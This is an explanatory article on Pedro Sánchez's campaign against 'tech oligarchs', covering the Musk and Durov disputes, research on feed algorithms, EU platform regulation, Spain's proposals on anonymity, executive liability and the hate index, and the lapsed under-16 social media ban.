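# Pedro Sánchez's campaign against tech oligarchs and platform algorithms

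## What did Sánchez accuse the owners of social media of, and how did Elon Musk reply?

Pedro Sánchez, a Socialist, has been prime minister of Spain since June 2018. Between 2024 and 2026 he campaigned, at home and at international forums, against the very rich owners of the largest social networks, whom he came to call tech oligarchs (*tecno-oligarcas*). He said they used their platforms to gain political power. He wanted to end anonymity online, open the platforms' algorithms to inspection, make executives personally liable and keep children under 16 off social media. In 2026 he extended the argument to artificial intelligence.

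He made these proposals from a weak position in parliament. His Spanish Socialist Workers' Party (PSOE) governed with Sumar, an alliance to its left, but the two lacked a majority in the 350-seat Congress, so every bill needed other parties' votes. In October 2026, after parliament rejected two housing decrees, he called an early election, which he lost on 29 November. The conservative People's Party won 132 seats, the far-right Vox 52 and the PSOE 116, according to Xinhua's *Spanish PM Sanchez steps down as PSOE leader after election defeat* (2026). The two parties of the right therefore have 184 seats, eight more than a majority. Some counts give 186 seats because they include a joint list of the People's Party and UPN, a regional party from Navarre, as Elia (2026) explained in *El PSOE lidera el voto CERA y arrebata un escaño al BNG*. By 5 December, with counting still under way, votes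 from Spaniards abroad had raised the PSOE's total to 117. Sánchez resigned as party leader on 30 November and gave up his new seat in Congress, but he remains caretaker prime minister until a new government takes office.

The term "recommendation algorithm" recurs throughout Sánchez's campaign. It refers to the software that decides which posts each user of a social network sees, and in what order. The software usually ranks posts by how likely the user is to react to them, which it estimates from what that user and similar users did before.

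The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law that sets the duties of online platforms. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms, which have the strictest duties. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections and children, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

### From the press to the platforms

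Sánchez's complaints about the digital world began with his opponents in Spain. In April 2024, after a Madrid judge opened an inquiry into his wife, he published a letter on X blaming the right-wing parties and a far-right "digital galaxy" for a campaign of harassment, and he took five days to decide whether to stay in office. The democracy plan his government approved that September dealt largely with the press, including who owns news outlets and how much public advertising they receive. In the later argument about censorship, his critics could point out that he had begun with outlets that attacked him.

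By January 2025 Sánchez was targeting the platforms and their owners. On Monday 20 January he urged Europe to fight back against a new tech "caste" that sought to control Western governments through social media, as AFP reported in The Local's *Spain's PM calls for end of anonymous social media accounts*. Two days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he put aside a planned speech on Spain's economy and made his case most fully. The government published the transcript as *Intervención del Presidente de Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el “Key Speech”* (2025).

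Sánchez began by conceding that social media had, for a while, partly fulfilled its founders' promise to unite people and strengthen democracy. About five billion people had joined, and citizens could speak in public without going through governments or newspapers. He said Me Too and Fridays for Future would have been impossible without it. He then blamed the platforms for bullying, hate speech, sexual offences, lost privacy, anxiety and loneliness. He said they had also concentrated wealth and power in a few hands, harming social cohesion, mental health and democracy.

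Sánchez said social networks damage democracy in three ways. First, 280 characters or a 30-second video cannot explain a trade-off, so politicians write catchphrases for people who already agree with them, and the public becomes more divided and easier to manipulate. Second, the networks spread falsehoods, which he said the owners could stop but choose not to, because falsehoods bring clicks and advertisers and help the owners' political agenda. The third, which he called the most terrible, is unfair political competition. He said bots inflate some voices, paid placement distorts searches, and the companies engineer their feed algorithms "to hide certain political views and foster others".

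Sánchez said all this was deliberate. He blamed foreign powers such as Russia, "anti-system" parties that wanted chaos so they could seize power, and a small group of "techno-billionaires" who already had economic power and now wanted political power too.

Sánchez spoke as if these mechanisms depended on one another, but a listener can accept some and doubt others. A character limit would make debate shallower even if every feed were chronological and every owner well-intentioned. Profiting from falsehood requires owners who tolerate what sells. Only unfair competition, his most serious accusation, requires someone to tilt the ranking on purpose, and he offered no evidence that any particular platform had done so.

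Sánchez concluded that social media had become a common resource of humanity, like the oceans, and that society could no longer treat the platforms as ordinary businesses that owners may run at will. He said he had considered leaving them himself but had decided they were too important to abandon. He would therefore ask other European leaders to tie accounts to real identities, inspect algorithms and hold chief executives personally accountable.

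Two weeks later, on 5 February 2025, he repeated much of this in Madrid at the launch of a Digital Rights Observatory. According to La Moncloa's official summary, *Pedro Sánchez announces new initiatives* (2025), he now alleged a "systematically designed, planned and executed plan" by Russia, anti-system forces and a small group of millionaires. He said the millionaires sat directly in cabinets, "without masks or mediators", evidently a reference to Musk's place beside Donald Trump. He also said that thousands of bots had spread hoaxes during the Valencia floods and that online hate crimes in Spain had risen 32% in a year. Yet he said in the same speech that the owners wanted political power mainly for money, which does not fit easily with a common plan. A company seeking advertising revenue and a foreign state seeking to weaken Spain may benefit from the same viral lie without coordinating.

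A year later, Sánchez had shifted his emphasis from conspiracy to lawlessness. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 3 February 2026, he described social media as a failed state where "laws are ignored and crimes are tolerated", according to the government's own account, *Pedro Sánchez announces that Spain will ban access to digital platforms* (La Moncloa, 2026). The comparison is useful to a head of government because the remedy for a failed state is to enforce the law, whatever the motives of those who run it. He also gave children more prominence. At Davos he had mentioned them mainly as one more reason to verify identities, but in Dubai he led with a social media ban for under-16s, the best known of five measures that Spain would take without waiting for Brussels.

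Sánchez's language grew harsher over time. In his Davos speech he spoke of "techno-billionaires" and "tycoons", but not "oligarchs". By 5 February 2026 he was accusing "tech oligarchs" of spreading lies about Spain, as Reuters' *Spain’s Sanchez* (2026) put it. He may have used the term earlier, but it became his trademark during that week's quarrel.

The campaign won the support of Shoshana Zuboff, the emerita Harvard professor who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. In July 2026 she said that Sánchez had understood the "democratic emergency" perhaps better than any other current political leader. ElHuffPost's *Shoshana Zuboff, profesora emérita de Harvard* (2026) also reported her charge that the technology giants have built a "for-profit totalitarianism" on the mass extraction of personal information. Her theory overlaps with his, but she sees the root of the trouble as the business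 of collecting data, which would exist even if the owners were apolitical. Her support therefore strengthens his argument about money more than his claim that the owners have a plan.

### Do algorithms polarise people and favour one side?

Sánchez said at Davos that academic research was there for anyone who wanted to see it. That research gives him mixed support. He merged the claim that recommendation algorithms favour certain politics with the claim that they make users more hostile to each other, but the best studies treat the two separately.

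Sánchez has strong evidence for the first accusation, most of it about Musk's own network. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned almost 5,000 active users in the United States to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more with the platform and shifted to the right on several questions, including the criminal investigations of Trump and the war in Ukraine. They also became roughly five percentage points more likely to prioritize the issues that Republicans stressed. The algorithm showed them more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news media, and they began to follow conservative activists.

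Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who did so kept the accounts they had already followed, so their feeds did not return to what they would have been without it. This suggests that an off switch alone may not repair the damage.

The tilt probably doesn't show by itself that the owner engineered it. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena, O'Brien and colleagues, 2021) drew on a long-running test in which Twitter had kept nearly two million accounts on a chronological feed. In six of seven countries, including Spain, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The data came from 2020, two years before Musk bought the company, when Twitter was run by the managers who soon afterward expelled Trump. A ranking system designed to maximize engagement can evidently favor the right even if its owner doesn't intend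 it. Sánchez was right that the platform was tilted, but he had much less evidence for his claim about who was responsible.

The evidence on polarisation is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in hostility between the parties' supporters, whichever way users switched. Nor did Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, who moved a random part of more than 40,000 consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes barely moved. (Other researchers later objected that Meta had changed its normal ranking during those months to hold back misinformation, which would make the ordinary algorithm look milder than it was.)

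A more targeted test found an effect. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, built a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 American campaign. For ten days, some saw fewer posts expressing partisan hatred or contempt for democratic rules, and others saw more. Seeing fewer made people about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. The effect is small, but the only intervention was ten days of reordering.

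None of these experiments can settle Sánchez's largest claim, which is about how a decade of politicians, newspapers and everybody else adapting to the platforms affects a whole country's public debate. Each experiment changed some individuals' feeds for days or months while that adaptation continued around them, and nobody can assign countries at random. On present evidence, it is reasonable to believe that ranking affects political views on X, but it is unclear how much of the general rise in hostility it explains.

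Some of Sánchez's supporting facts were weaker than they sounded. His figure that false news is 70% more likely to be shared matches a finding in *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which studied Twitter from 2006 to 2017. But the paper also found that bots spread true and false stories at about the same rate, and that people accounted for the difference. His statement that bots drive nearly half of internet traffic resembles an estimate by the security company Imperva. That estimate counts every automated visit to a website, including those by search engines' crawlers, so it reveals little about fake accounts.

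Sánchez's worst lapse was his claim that Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, had admitted in an interview that tech billionaires want to overthrow democracy. Thiel did write, in a 2009 essay called *The Education of a Libertarian*, that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. That is a disturbing view for a man with his influence, but he was speaking only for himself, and he proposed escaping from politics into cyberspace, outer space or settlements at sea.

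### The quarrel with Musk and Durov

Sánchez had attacked Musk before Davos. On 8 January 2025, as Spain began commemorating 50 years since the death of the dictator Francisco Franco, he accused Musk of leading an "international reactionary" movement that "openly attacks our institutions" and "foments hatred", according to Adnkronos' *Sanchez, 'Musk openly attacks our institutions and foments hatred'* (2025). He also spoke of support for the heirs of Nazism. He was referring to Musk's endorsement of the far-right Alternative for Germany in December 2024, before Germany's election, and to Musk's use of his own network to attack the leaders of Germany and Britain.

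The exchange became personal a year later, first over migration. At the start of February 2026, Musk criticised Spain's decision to give legal status to around half a million migrants, and Sánchez answered him. Sánchez gave his Dubai speech later that week. That day, Musk wrote on X that "Dirty Sánchez is a tyrant and a traitor to the people of Spain", according to *Sánchez announces he will ban social media for those under 16* (Rius and Pérez, 2026). He also called the prime minister a "totalitarian fascist", which El País quoted in its headline, *Elon Musk llama a Pedro Sánchez “tirano” y “fascista totalitario”* (2026).

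Calling Sánchez a "tyrant" at least suggests an argument, that a state which polices platforms polices its citizens. But in his reported remarks, Musk did not explain which of the five measures was tyrannical or why, and "traitor" relates to the dispute about migrants.

A day later, Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, argued against the measures in a message that Telegram sent to its users in Spain. He warned that they could make the country "a surveillance state under the guise of 'protection'" and would lead to mass data collection and censorship, as Spain in English (2026) reported. There is a plausible mechanism for both. A platform cannot tell who is under 16 without checking everybody, so a rule for children also produces records about adults. And an executive who risks prosecution for leaving a post up, but risks nothing for taking it down, will remove doubtful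 posts.

Sánchez's wording made the second worry harder to dismiss. According to the government's summary of the Dubai speech, managers would answer for failing to remove content that breaks the law "or is considered hateful". A court can decide what breaks the law, but a critic of the government would want to know who decides what is hateful, and whether a savage attack on the government might qualify. At Davos, Sánchez had also listed the idea that the state is a scam against its citizens among the fake news he deplored. Many people would call that an opinion, however foolish. He did not need these extensions to argue for enforcing existing law on large companies, and they gave his opponents their best arguments.

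The government accused Durov of lying to erode trust in institutions, and its sources said that he was under investigation over possible involvement in serious crimes, the Catalan newspaper Ara reported. They also said that Spaniards could not live in a world where foreign techno-oligarchs "can flood our phones with propaganda" because a government had announced measures to protect minors. The attack on Durov's record did not refute his argument, but the remark about phones was fair. Durov, whom no Spaniard had elected, had used his control of a private service to send a political message to its users across the country, with no equivalent channel for a reply. The message also showed a power that owners have independently of algorithms.

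Sánchez personally answered a charge of spreading misinformation about Spain's plans with a joke on Musk's network: "Let the techno-oligarchs bark, Sancho, it's a sign that we're riding." He was adapting a saying that Spaniards commonly attribute to *Don Quixote*. It does not appear in the novel, as a columnist in Ara (2026) pointed out, and may come from a poem by Goethe.

Spanish parties did not simply side with either Sánchez or Musk. Sánchez's partners in Sumar wanted the government to leave X and Telegram altogether, while the People's Party claimed that it "had already raised" the idea of limiting minors' use of social media before he did, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *Sánchez responds to Musk and Durov* (2026). The age limit thus had support well beyond the government, but the right found the rest of the package, and Sánchez himself, harder to accept.

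Musk returned to migration on 18 February, when he called Sánchez a "traitor to Spain" and again used the name "Dirty Sánchez". Sánchez, who was visiting India, said he had not had time to read the post, but he still responded. He said the cause of insecurity was "these tycoons who think the world belongs to them", not foreign minors (translation from González, 2026, *Sánchez responds to Musk’s latest attacks*). By now neither man was discussing platform regulation, and each was using the other as a convenient opponent in the argument about immigration that he wanted to have with his own public.

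Sánchez continued this theme in the election campaign. On 10 November 2026, RT en Español's *Trump, Milei y Musk* (2026) reported that he had attacked the tech oligarchs and the global right for trying to subdue Spain, and had said that no capital but Madrid would govern the country. RT belongs to the Russian state, which Sánchez counts among the culprits, so its choice of emphasis calls for some caution. Either way, he treated Musk as a foreign enemy, alongside Trump and Argentina's president, Javier Milei. Two days before the vote, *Todo con la IA pero sin la IA* (del Castillo, 2026) described a campaign in which the parties flooded social networks with AI-generated propaganda but avoided the subject of toxic algorithms.

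## How would ending anonymity, opening algorithms and making executives liable work?

Sánchez needed the other EU leaders' agreement to put the three Davos measures into force. EU law governs both the identity wallet and the inspection of large platforms, and it restricts what Spain may demand of X, Meta and TikTok, which run their European business from Ireland. By his Dubai speech in February 2026, he had turned to national measures. He kept executive liability, added a new crime and a hate index, and left out the plan to link accounts to identities.

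### Tying accounts to an identity wallet

The EU digital identity wallet is a phone app that lets people prove who they are, or a single fact about themselves, online. EU law requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026. Sánchez wanted to "force all these platforms to link every user account" to it, according to The Sociable's transcript. Under this arrangement, called pseudonymity, users could still post under an invented name, but authorities could link that name to a real person if they suspected a crime. *Pedro Sánchez advances new initiatives* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025) records that two weeks later, in Madrid, he compared the plan with the rule that nobody may drive a car without registration. The comparison is fair up to a point, because the police can trace a number plate to a name and a passer-by cannot.

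Suppose Marta, a nurse in Zaragoza, wants to write about her hospital under the name Cierzo. When she registers, the platform requests proof from her wallet that a real person is opening the account, and she approves the request on her phone. Other users see only Cierzo. She can criticise her managers for years without anyone looking up her identity. Then a colleague reports that Cierzo has threatened to kill him. The police take the complaint to a judge. If the judge decides that the suspicion justifies an order, it goes to whoever holds the link between Cierzo and Marta.

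Under the wallet's present rules, nobody holds it. Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, which created the wallet, makes its use voluntary and forbids disadvantaging people who decline it. The largest platforms must let users log in with the wallet if they ask to, but cannot require it. Businesses must also accept pseudonyms unless EU or national law requires identification. The wallet creates a different pseudonym for each website and stores it encrypted on the phone. The platform would have only a code that reveals nothing about Marta, and the state that issued her wallet is not allowed to track where she uses it. The judge could send the order to both and still not learn her name.

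Sánchez's plan thus needed new legislation to make identification compulsory and to require somebody to keep a record of who is behind each account. La Moncloa's official report of his speech, *Pedro Sánchez sets out three measures to regulate social networks* (2025), does not mention who would keep this record.

Judges already have other ways to find Marta. Most platforms hold a user's phone number, email address and the internet addresses from which they connected, and her internet provider can match an internet address to a customer. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let a Spanish judge or prosecutor send an order for such data directly to a platform's office in Dublin, which normally has ten days to comply. Harassers who don't hide their connection can thus be traced without the wallet. The wallet would help most with those who do, but a bot farm in Russia could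 register its accounts as belonging to users outside the EU, who have no wallet.

Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have long objected to identity requirements because they deter lawful speech. A whistleblower, a gay teenager or an exile from a dictatorship has to trust that the record of their identity will never leak and that no later government will misuse it. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended in 2015 that states not require identification for using online services. *At Davos, Spanish PM Pedro Sánchez Just Said the Quiet Part* (2025), an article on the commentary blog Naked Capitalism, made a more sweeping objection, treating the speech as confirmation of the blog's warnings about digital identity systems worldwide.

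Sánchez replied that authorities would unmask people only in case of a crime. This would protect Marta from her managers, but the protection depends on what counts as a crime. In Spain that includes glorifying terrorism and insulting the Crown, and the rapper Pablo Hasél went to prison in 2021 for tweets and songs that courts had ruled did both. An EU-wide rule would give every other member government the same power. Requiring a court order protects users from curious officials, but it protects them less from bad laws and not at all from hackers.

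South Korea tried something close to this from 2007, when its largest websites had to verify the identity of anyone who posted, although users could still display a nickname. The country's communications regulator found that malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0% of the total. *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (Daegon Cho, 2011) found a significant fall in abusive language overall, so the law probably had some effect, but the regulator's figures suggest it was small. In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of some 50 million people. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down in August 2012. It found that the law had not clearly reduced illegal posts, and that it discouraged speech, exposed personal data and drove users to foreign sites.

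The wallet is better designed than the Korean system, in which websites collected national identity numbers. It can confirm a fact about Marta without giving the platform her name or number, so a thief who broke into the platform would find much less. But it has this advantage because it doesn't link people to their pseudonyms, and Sánchez wanted to create that link. A separate, well-guarded body could hold the record of who uses each pseudonym, but a thief would then have one target instead of many. The Korean result on abuse is also discouraging for him, since Koreans knew that the authorities could identify them and most of those who posted abuse continued.

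By December 2026 neither the EU nor Spain had required platforms to link accounts to the wallet.

### What inspectors can already see

Sánchez's second measure was to "open the black box of algorithms". The DSA already required much of this disclosure. Platforms must explain the main criteria their recommendation algorithms use. The largest must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, repeat their risk assessments every year and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can demand internal documents, question staff, enter offices and order access to databases and algorithms. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request non-public data to study risks such as damage to elections. Five days before the Davos speech, the Commission had used these powers to ask X for internal documents on its algorithm and recent changes to it.

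The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which opened in Seville in 2023, is the Commission's technical unit for this work. Its specialists test platforms' systems, examine the companies' risk reports and help with inspections, but only the Commission can open a case or impose a fine.

Sánchez wanted ECAT to be able to inspect social networks "without limitations". Taken literally, this would give the unit powers of its own and remove the requirement that each demand for data be necessary for enforcing the law. Companies can now challenge excessive demands in court, and a judge is unlikely to accept a power with no limits. His promise in Madrid to strengthen ECAT's budget and staff was more practical. Few people can run experiments on a live ranking system, and reading the code is a poor substitute for those experiments. X published part of its code in 2023, but outsiders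 cannot work out which posts it favours without the trained model and the data.

A more serious problem is that Sánchez wanted inspectors to check algorithms against the EU's "legal and moral requirements". A court can review whether a company broke the law. If officials may also enforce moral requirements, they gain influence over which opinions reach an audience, the same power he objects to Musk having. Defenders of the DSA can answer that it deals with how a service works. European regulators' report on systemic risks, as summarised by eucrim, concentrates on design and large-scale effects rather than individual pieces of content. That is a good defence of the DSA as written, but not of the word "moral", which Sánchez would have done better to leave out.

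The Commission has been slow to use its powers against X's algorithm. The case it opened in December 2023 covered illegal content and the algorithm's risks as well as several simpler matters, according to IT-Online. The simpler matters led to the only penalty so far, a €120 million fine in December 2025 for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and too little data for researchers. *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for complying on transparency and researchers' access. X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

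In its latest step on the algorithm, the Commission extended that part of its case against X on 26 January 2026 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is now also examining X's switch to a recommendation algorithm based on Grok, the AI model of Musk's company xAI, according to PPC Land. After almost three years, the Commission has not decided whether X's ranking breaks the law.

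Companies' own risk reports are no substitute for outside inspection. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X's three annual reports never assessed Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the network. Outside inspection matters more if a company can choose which parts of its service to examine, and Sánchez has a strong case for it.

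The Commission went further against TikTok on 6 November 2026, when it reached the preliminary view that the "For You" feed breaks the DSA because the more a user watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed supplies. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials called this the first direct EU challenge to a major platform's engagement-based algorithm. TikTok can still contest the findings. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) argued that they also have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. The findings concern mental health, though, and political bias would be harder to prove because there is no agreed measure of a politically neutral feed.

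Spain had itself failed to implement the DSA fully. Each member state had to give a national regulator the powers to enforce the law on smaller platforms and handle complaints. Spain chose its competition authority, the CNMC, but did not give it those powers, and in May 2025 the Commission decided to take Spain and four other countries to court over such failures. That July, the cabinet sent Congress a bill to supply the powers (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *El Gobierno da luz verde al proyecto de ley*, 2025). The bill would also create a public register of who owns news outlets, which tied routine EU compliance to the government's more divisive plans for the press.

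### The algorithm crime and the hate index

In Dubai Sánchez announced that Spain would make it a crime to manipulate algorithms or amplify illegal content. On 2 July 2026 Sira Rego, the minister for youth and children, said that "digital caudillos" would answer for the harmful effects of their algorithms and could stand trial in Spain, according to ElHuffPost's *El Gobierno tipificará en el Código Penal la 'manipulación de algoritmos'* (2026). (A *caudillo* is a strongman, and Franco used the title.)

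Neither announcement defined manipulation. Every ranking involves choices, and engineers at large platforms change theirs constantly, so a criminal law would have to specify which changes are forbidden and with what intent. Parliament could create a narrow offence for executives who secretly order engineers to demote one party's posts during an election campaign while telling users that the feed is neutral. Prosecutors would need the order itself, because the experiments on X's feed show a tilt but not who intended it. An algorithm usually ranks a post before anyone has judged it illegal, so a fair offence of amplifying illegal content would apply only once the company knew the content was illegal. The trials in Spain that Rego promised would also require the defendant to appear. The United States extradites people to Spain only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, and American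 law broadly protects a company's choices about what to publish.

The other addition, the Hate and Polarisation Footprint (HODIO, its Spanish acronym), did begin operating, on 11 March 2026. The Inclusion Ministry built it to monitor Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and Facebook and publish a ranking of them, according to TrendWatching's *Spain launches a tool to measure the ‘hate footprint’*. The Spanish Eye (2026) reported that Sánchez said it would track, quantify and trace hateful content, and that the evidence could later support sanctions against platforms.

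The same ministry's racism observatory, OBERAXE, was already counting hateful posts on those five networks. According to OBERAXE's note on its method, its FARO system combines AI with the observatory's monitoring experience to find racist, xenophobic, Islamophobic, antisemitic and anti-Roma content. The observatory counted 64,625 items for October 2026, down 33%, and 22% of them attacked migrants in general (Zahinos González, 2026, *Los mensajes de odio en redes bajan un 33 % en octubre*). It is unclear how much the Footprint relies on FARO, and the October count does not rank platforms.

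Any such count is hard to interpret. The total depends on which words the software searches for and how much of each network it can see, so a platform that blocks outside searches may look cleaner than an open one. A fall of a third could mean less hatred, faster removal or a quieter month in the news. Software also misreads irony and can classify a post as hateful when it quotes an insult to condemn it. FARO's categories do not include hatred between supporters of rival parties, which is what most people would understand by polarisation. The share of all views that go to hateful posts would be a better measure, but only the platforms have that figure. OBERAXE's *Boletín de monitorización del discurso de odio en redes sociales* (2025) took a more defensible approach by examining how the five platforms responded to content reported to them.

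Opponents worried more about who was counting the posts. The European Conservative's *Spain Introduces HODIO To Monitor Social Media Content* (2026), from a right-wing outlet, warned of political control over public debate. Although researchers routinely count posts, and counting does not remove any, this count comes from a ministry whose migration policy many of the posts attack, and Sánchez himself connected it with sanctions. An independent statistics office using a published method would have been a better choice.

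### The restaurant owner and the platform owner

At Davos, Sánchez argued that tycoons should be personally liable "if their algorithms poison our society", just as the owner of a small restaurant is responsible if the food poisons customers, Cyprus Mail reported. He also complained that the largest fine on a social media company in the EU had been just 0.6% of its annual profit. That figure looks too low, because Meta's €1.2 billion privacy fine in 2023 was about 3% of its profit for the year. Still, a company can treat a 3% fine as a cost of doing business, so the threat of prison for executives could be a stronger deterrent.

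The restaurant comparison fits users' posts poorly. A restaurant owner chooses the ingredients and employs the cook, but a platform owner has no part in writing a stranger's post. The DSA reflects this difference by making a company that hosts users' posts liable for an illegal one only if it knows about the post and fails to remove it quickly. It also bars governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything their users publish.

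It works better for amplification, because software designed by the company, rather than any user, determines whether a post reaches two million strangers. But the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2021 case about YouTube that automatically recommending videos does not by itself show that a company knew about particular illegal ones. The DSA deals with amplification through its risk duties, which fall on the company and not on its executives.

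Sánchez's restaurant comparison also supports personal liability less than he implied. If a company runs the restaurant, the company normally compensates the customers, and a court will convict the owner only for a personal fault, such as knowingly serving spoiled meat. Harm from a platform would also be harder to prove, because no test comparable to a laboratory analysis of meat can show that one feed damaged a country's politics, least of all to the standard a criminal court requires.

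Spain had limited room to legislate. The DSA sets EU-wide rules, so member states may not add their own duties on the same matters. Only the Commission can enforce the special duties of the largest platforms. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled for Google, Meta and TikTok against Austria, holding that a country may not impose general obligations on platforms established in another member state. Spain can still define crimes and prosecute individuals. But if it punished a manager over a post for which the DSA protects the company, the manager would have a good argument that the Spanish law was invalid.

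Britain, which is outside the EU, has a more careful law. Under its Online Safety Act of 2023, a senior manager can go to prison for up to two years for failing to take reasonable steps to stop the company withholding information from the regulator, Ofcom. Managers can also be liable if, with their consent or through their neglect, the company defies certain Ofcom orders on protecting children. Their risk comes from disobeying a specific order, and leaving up a user's illegal post is not in itself a crime. This largely answers Durov's point that frightened executives will delete anything doubtful. Sánchez's Dubai formula has no such limit and extended to content "considered hateful".

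The Spanish government never chose between these models. In February 2025 it was "studying" how to hold managers liable, and a year later Sánchez announced a reform. On 3 July 2026 the government was still preparing the change to the criminal code, according to Qué!'s *El Gobierno prepara una reforma penal contra la manipulación de algoritmos* (2026). It appears never to have introduced a separate bill on executive liability or the algorithm crime. It may have meant to add them to its bill on protecting minors, but that bill lapsed in October, and neither measure became law.

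## What happened to the ban on social media for under-16s?

Spain never introduced the ban. The minors bill, which contained it, was still in a congressional committee when Sánchez called the early election, and it lapsed when parliament was dissolved on 6 October 2026. By then the ban in the bill had changed somewhat from the one he had announced in Dubai.

### From a consent rule to a licence

Since 2018, Spanish data protection law has let children consent to the use of their personal data from the age of 14, while younger children need a parent's consent. A social network cannot run an account without processing data, so 14 became in practice the minimum age for joining without a parent's permission. Platforms mostly relied on the age that users gave. María del Mar Sánchez Vera, a professor who studies educational technology, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Pedro Sánchez announces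 that Spain will ban children under 16* (2026) that children under 14 are on the platforms anyway.

The cabinet approved a first draft of the minors bill in June 2024 and sent the bill to Congress in March 2025. That version raised the age for joining social media without a parent's permission from 14 to 16, so a 15-year-old could still have joined with permission. It also required phone makers to include free parental controls and made it a crime to spread sexual deepfakes. In Dubai, Sánchez went further, saying Spain would keep under-16s off social media altogether by forcing platforms to verify ages effectively.

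The PSOE and Sumar then agreed on a more complicated ban, as El Plural's *PSOE y Sumar pactan prohibir el acceso de menores de 16 años* (2026) reported on 2 July. Their amendments barred under-16s from social networks with "harmful content" for children. According to Santos's *La ley que prohibiría las redes sociales a menores de 16 años* (2026), a platform could have admitted them only if it showed the competition authority, the CNMC, that its design was not addictive, that it did not expose minors to harmful content or behaviour, that it protected their privacy, and that it gave them effective tools against unwanted contact. Even then, under-16s would have needed their parents' permission.

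The amended bill was closer to a licence than a ban, and in one respect it was better. A flat ban gives companies no reason to make their services safer for children they must exclude anyway, whereas the amended bill would have let a company keep its 15-year-old users if it removed its addictive features.

It would have been hard to apply, though. Somebody would have had to decide whether autoplay or a counter of consecutive days' use was addictive. Cuéllar del Rey (2026) pointed out in *¿Cuándo se aprobará en España la restricción de las redes sociales?* that the law would still have needed a separate regulation to settle how it worked. The CNMC did not yet have even its basic DSA powers. EU law was another obstacle. The Commission accepts that a country may set a minimum age, but a Spanish regulator that approved or rejected Instagram's design would have been doing much of the Commission's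 job.

The two parties also used the bill to define the algorithm crime that Sánchez had left vague. According to Santos, it would have covered platforms that used their algorithms to amplify harmful material, including incitement to suicide, child sexual abuse, sexual deepfakes and hate crimes. Executives would have been criminally liable if they knew of the effect and did nothing. This knowledge requirement made the crime narrower than the Dubai formula. But ignoring a removal order would also have had criminal consequences, even if the order came from an official and not a judge.

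### Proving an age without giving a name

Any version of the limit required age verification stronger than ticking a box. Suppose Leo, who is 16, wants an Instagram account. He installs an age app and scans his national identity card with it. A public body confirms that the card is genuine and sends his phone a digitally signed pass showing only that the holder is at least 16. When he registers, Instagram asks for this proof, and he approves the request. Instagram checks the signature and opens the account without receiving his name, card number or date of birth. The public body does not learn which site asked.

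If Leo shows the same simple signed pass to five websites, they can compare records and work out that he is one person. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this. His phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid pass without showing the pass, and each proof looks different, so nobody can connect it to Leo, which is the opposite of what Sánchez's Davos plan required. Paloma Llaneza, a lawyer who runs a digital identity consultancy, told Science Media Centre Spain that the EU identity wallet can prove that someone is over 16 in this way. The Commission has also built a separate age app, which its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called "technically ready" in April, as Euronews (2026) reported.

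The check is easiest to evade at home, because it proves only that the person who set up the app is over 16. An older sister can approve the request on her phone and hand the account to a younger sibling. A 14-year-old can also use a VPN, which makes a phone appear to be in another country, where the platform doesn't require the check. A check at registration doesn't cover accounts that children already have, so platforms have to estimate those users' ages from other data.

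Privacy depends on which age-check method people use. Llaneza said that when she tried to open a direct message on the social network Bluesky, she had to choose between a credit card, a face scan and a scan of her identity card. A child can borrow a parent's credit card, and the two scans give a private company data that it might keep or later sell along with the business. Durov's warning about mass data collection is reasonable if platforms rely on methods like these, but much weaker if the law makes them accept anonymous proof of age.

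Even the best version inconveniences adults, since everyone has to prove their age. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Simeon de Brouwer, of the digital rights network EDRi, objected to the Commission's similar plan because people without identity documents or a smartphone could lose access. A mobile app alone would not solve that. A post office or town hall could issue passes in person, but somebody would have to pay for the service and make sure it did not keep a list of the people who used it.

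### Eight months in Congress

Sánchez said in Dubai that the government would approve the ban and other measures the following week. The bill then made so little progress that in mid-June the PSOE was looking for a way to revive the debate, according to El Plural's *El PSOE buscará reactivar el debate de la prohibición* (2026). The small cross-party group of deputies that prepares the text for the justice committee met before the summer, and PSOE sources said they were "satisfied" with an agreement among left-wing parties and their allies. Europa Press' *Rego confía en aprobar "a la vuelta de verano" la ley* (2026) reported that the minister, Sira Rego, was confident in August that the law would pass after the holidays.

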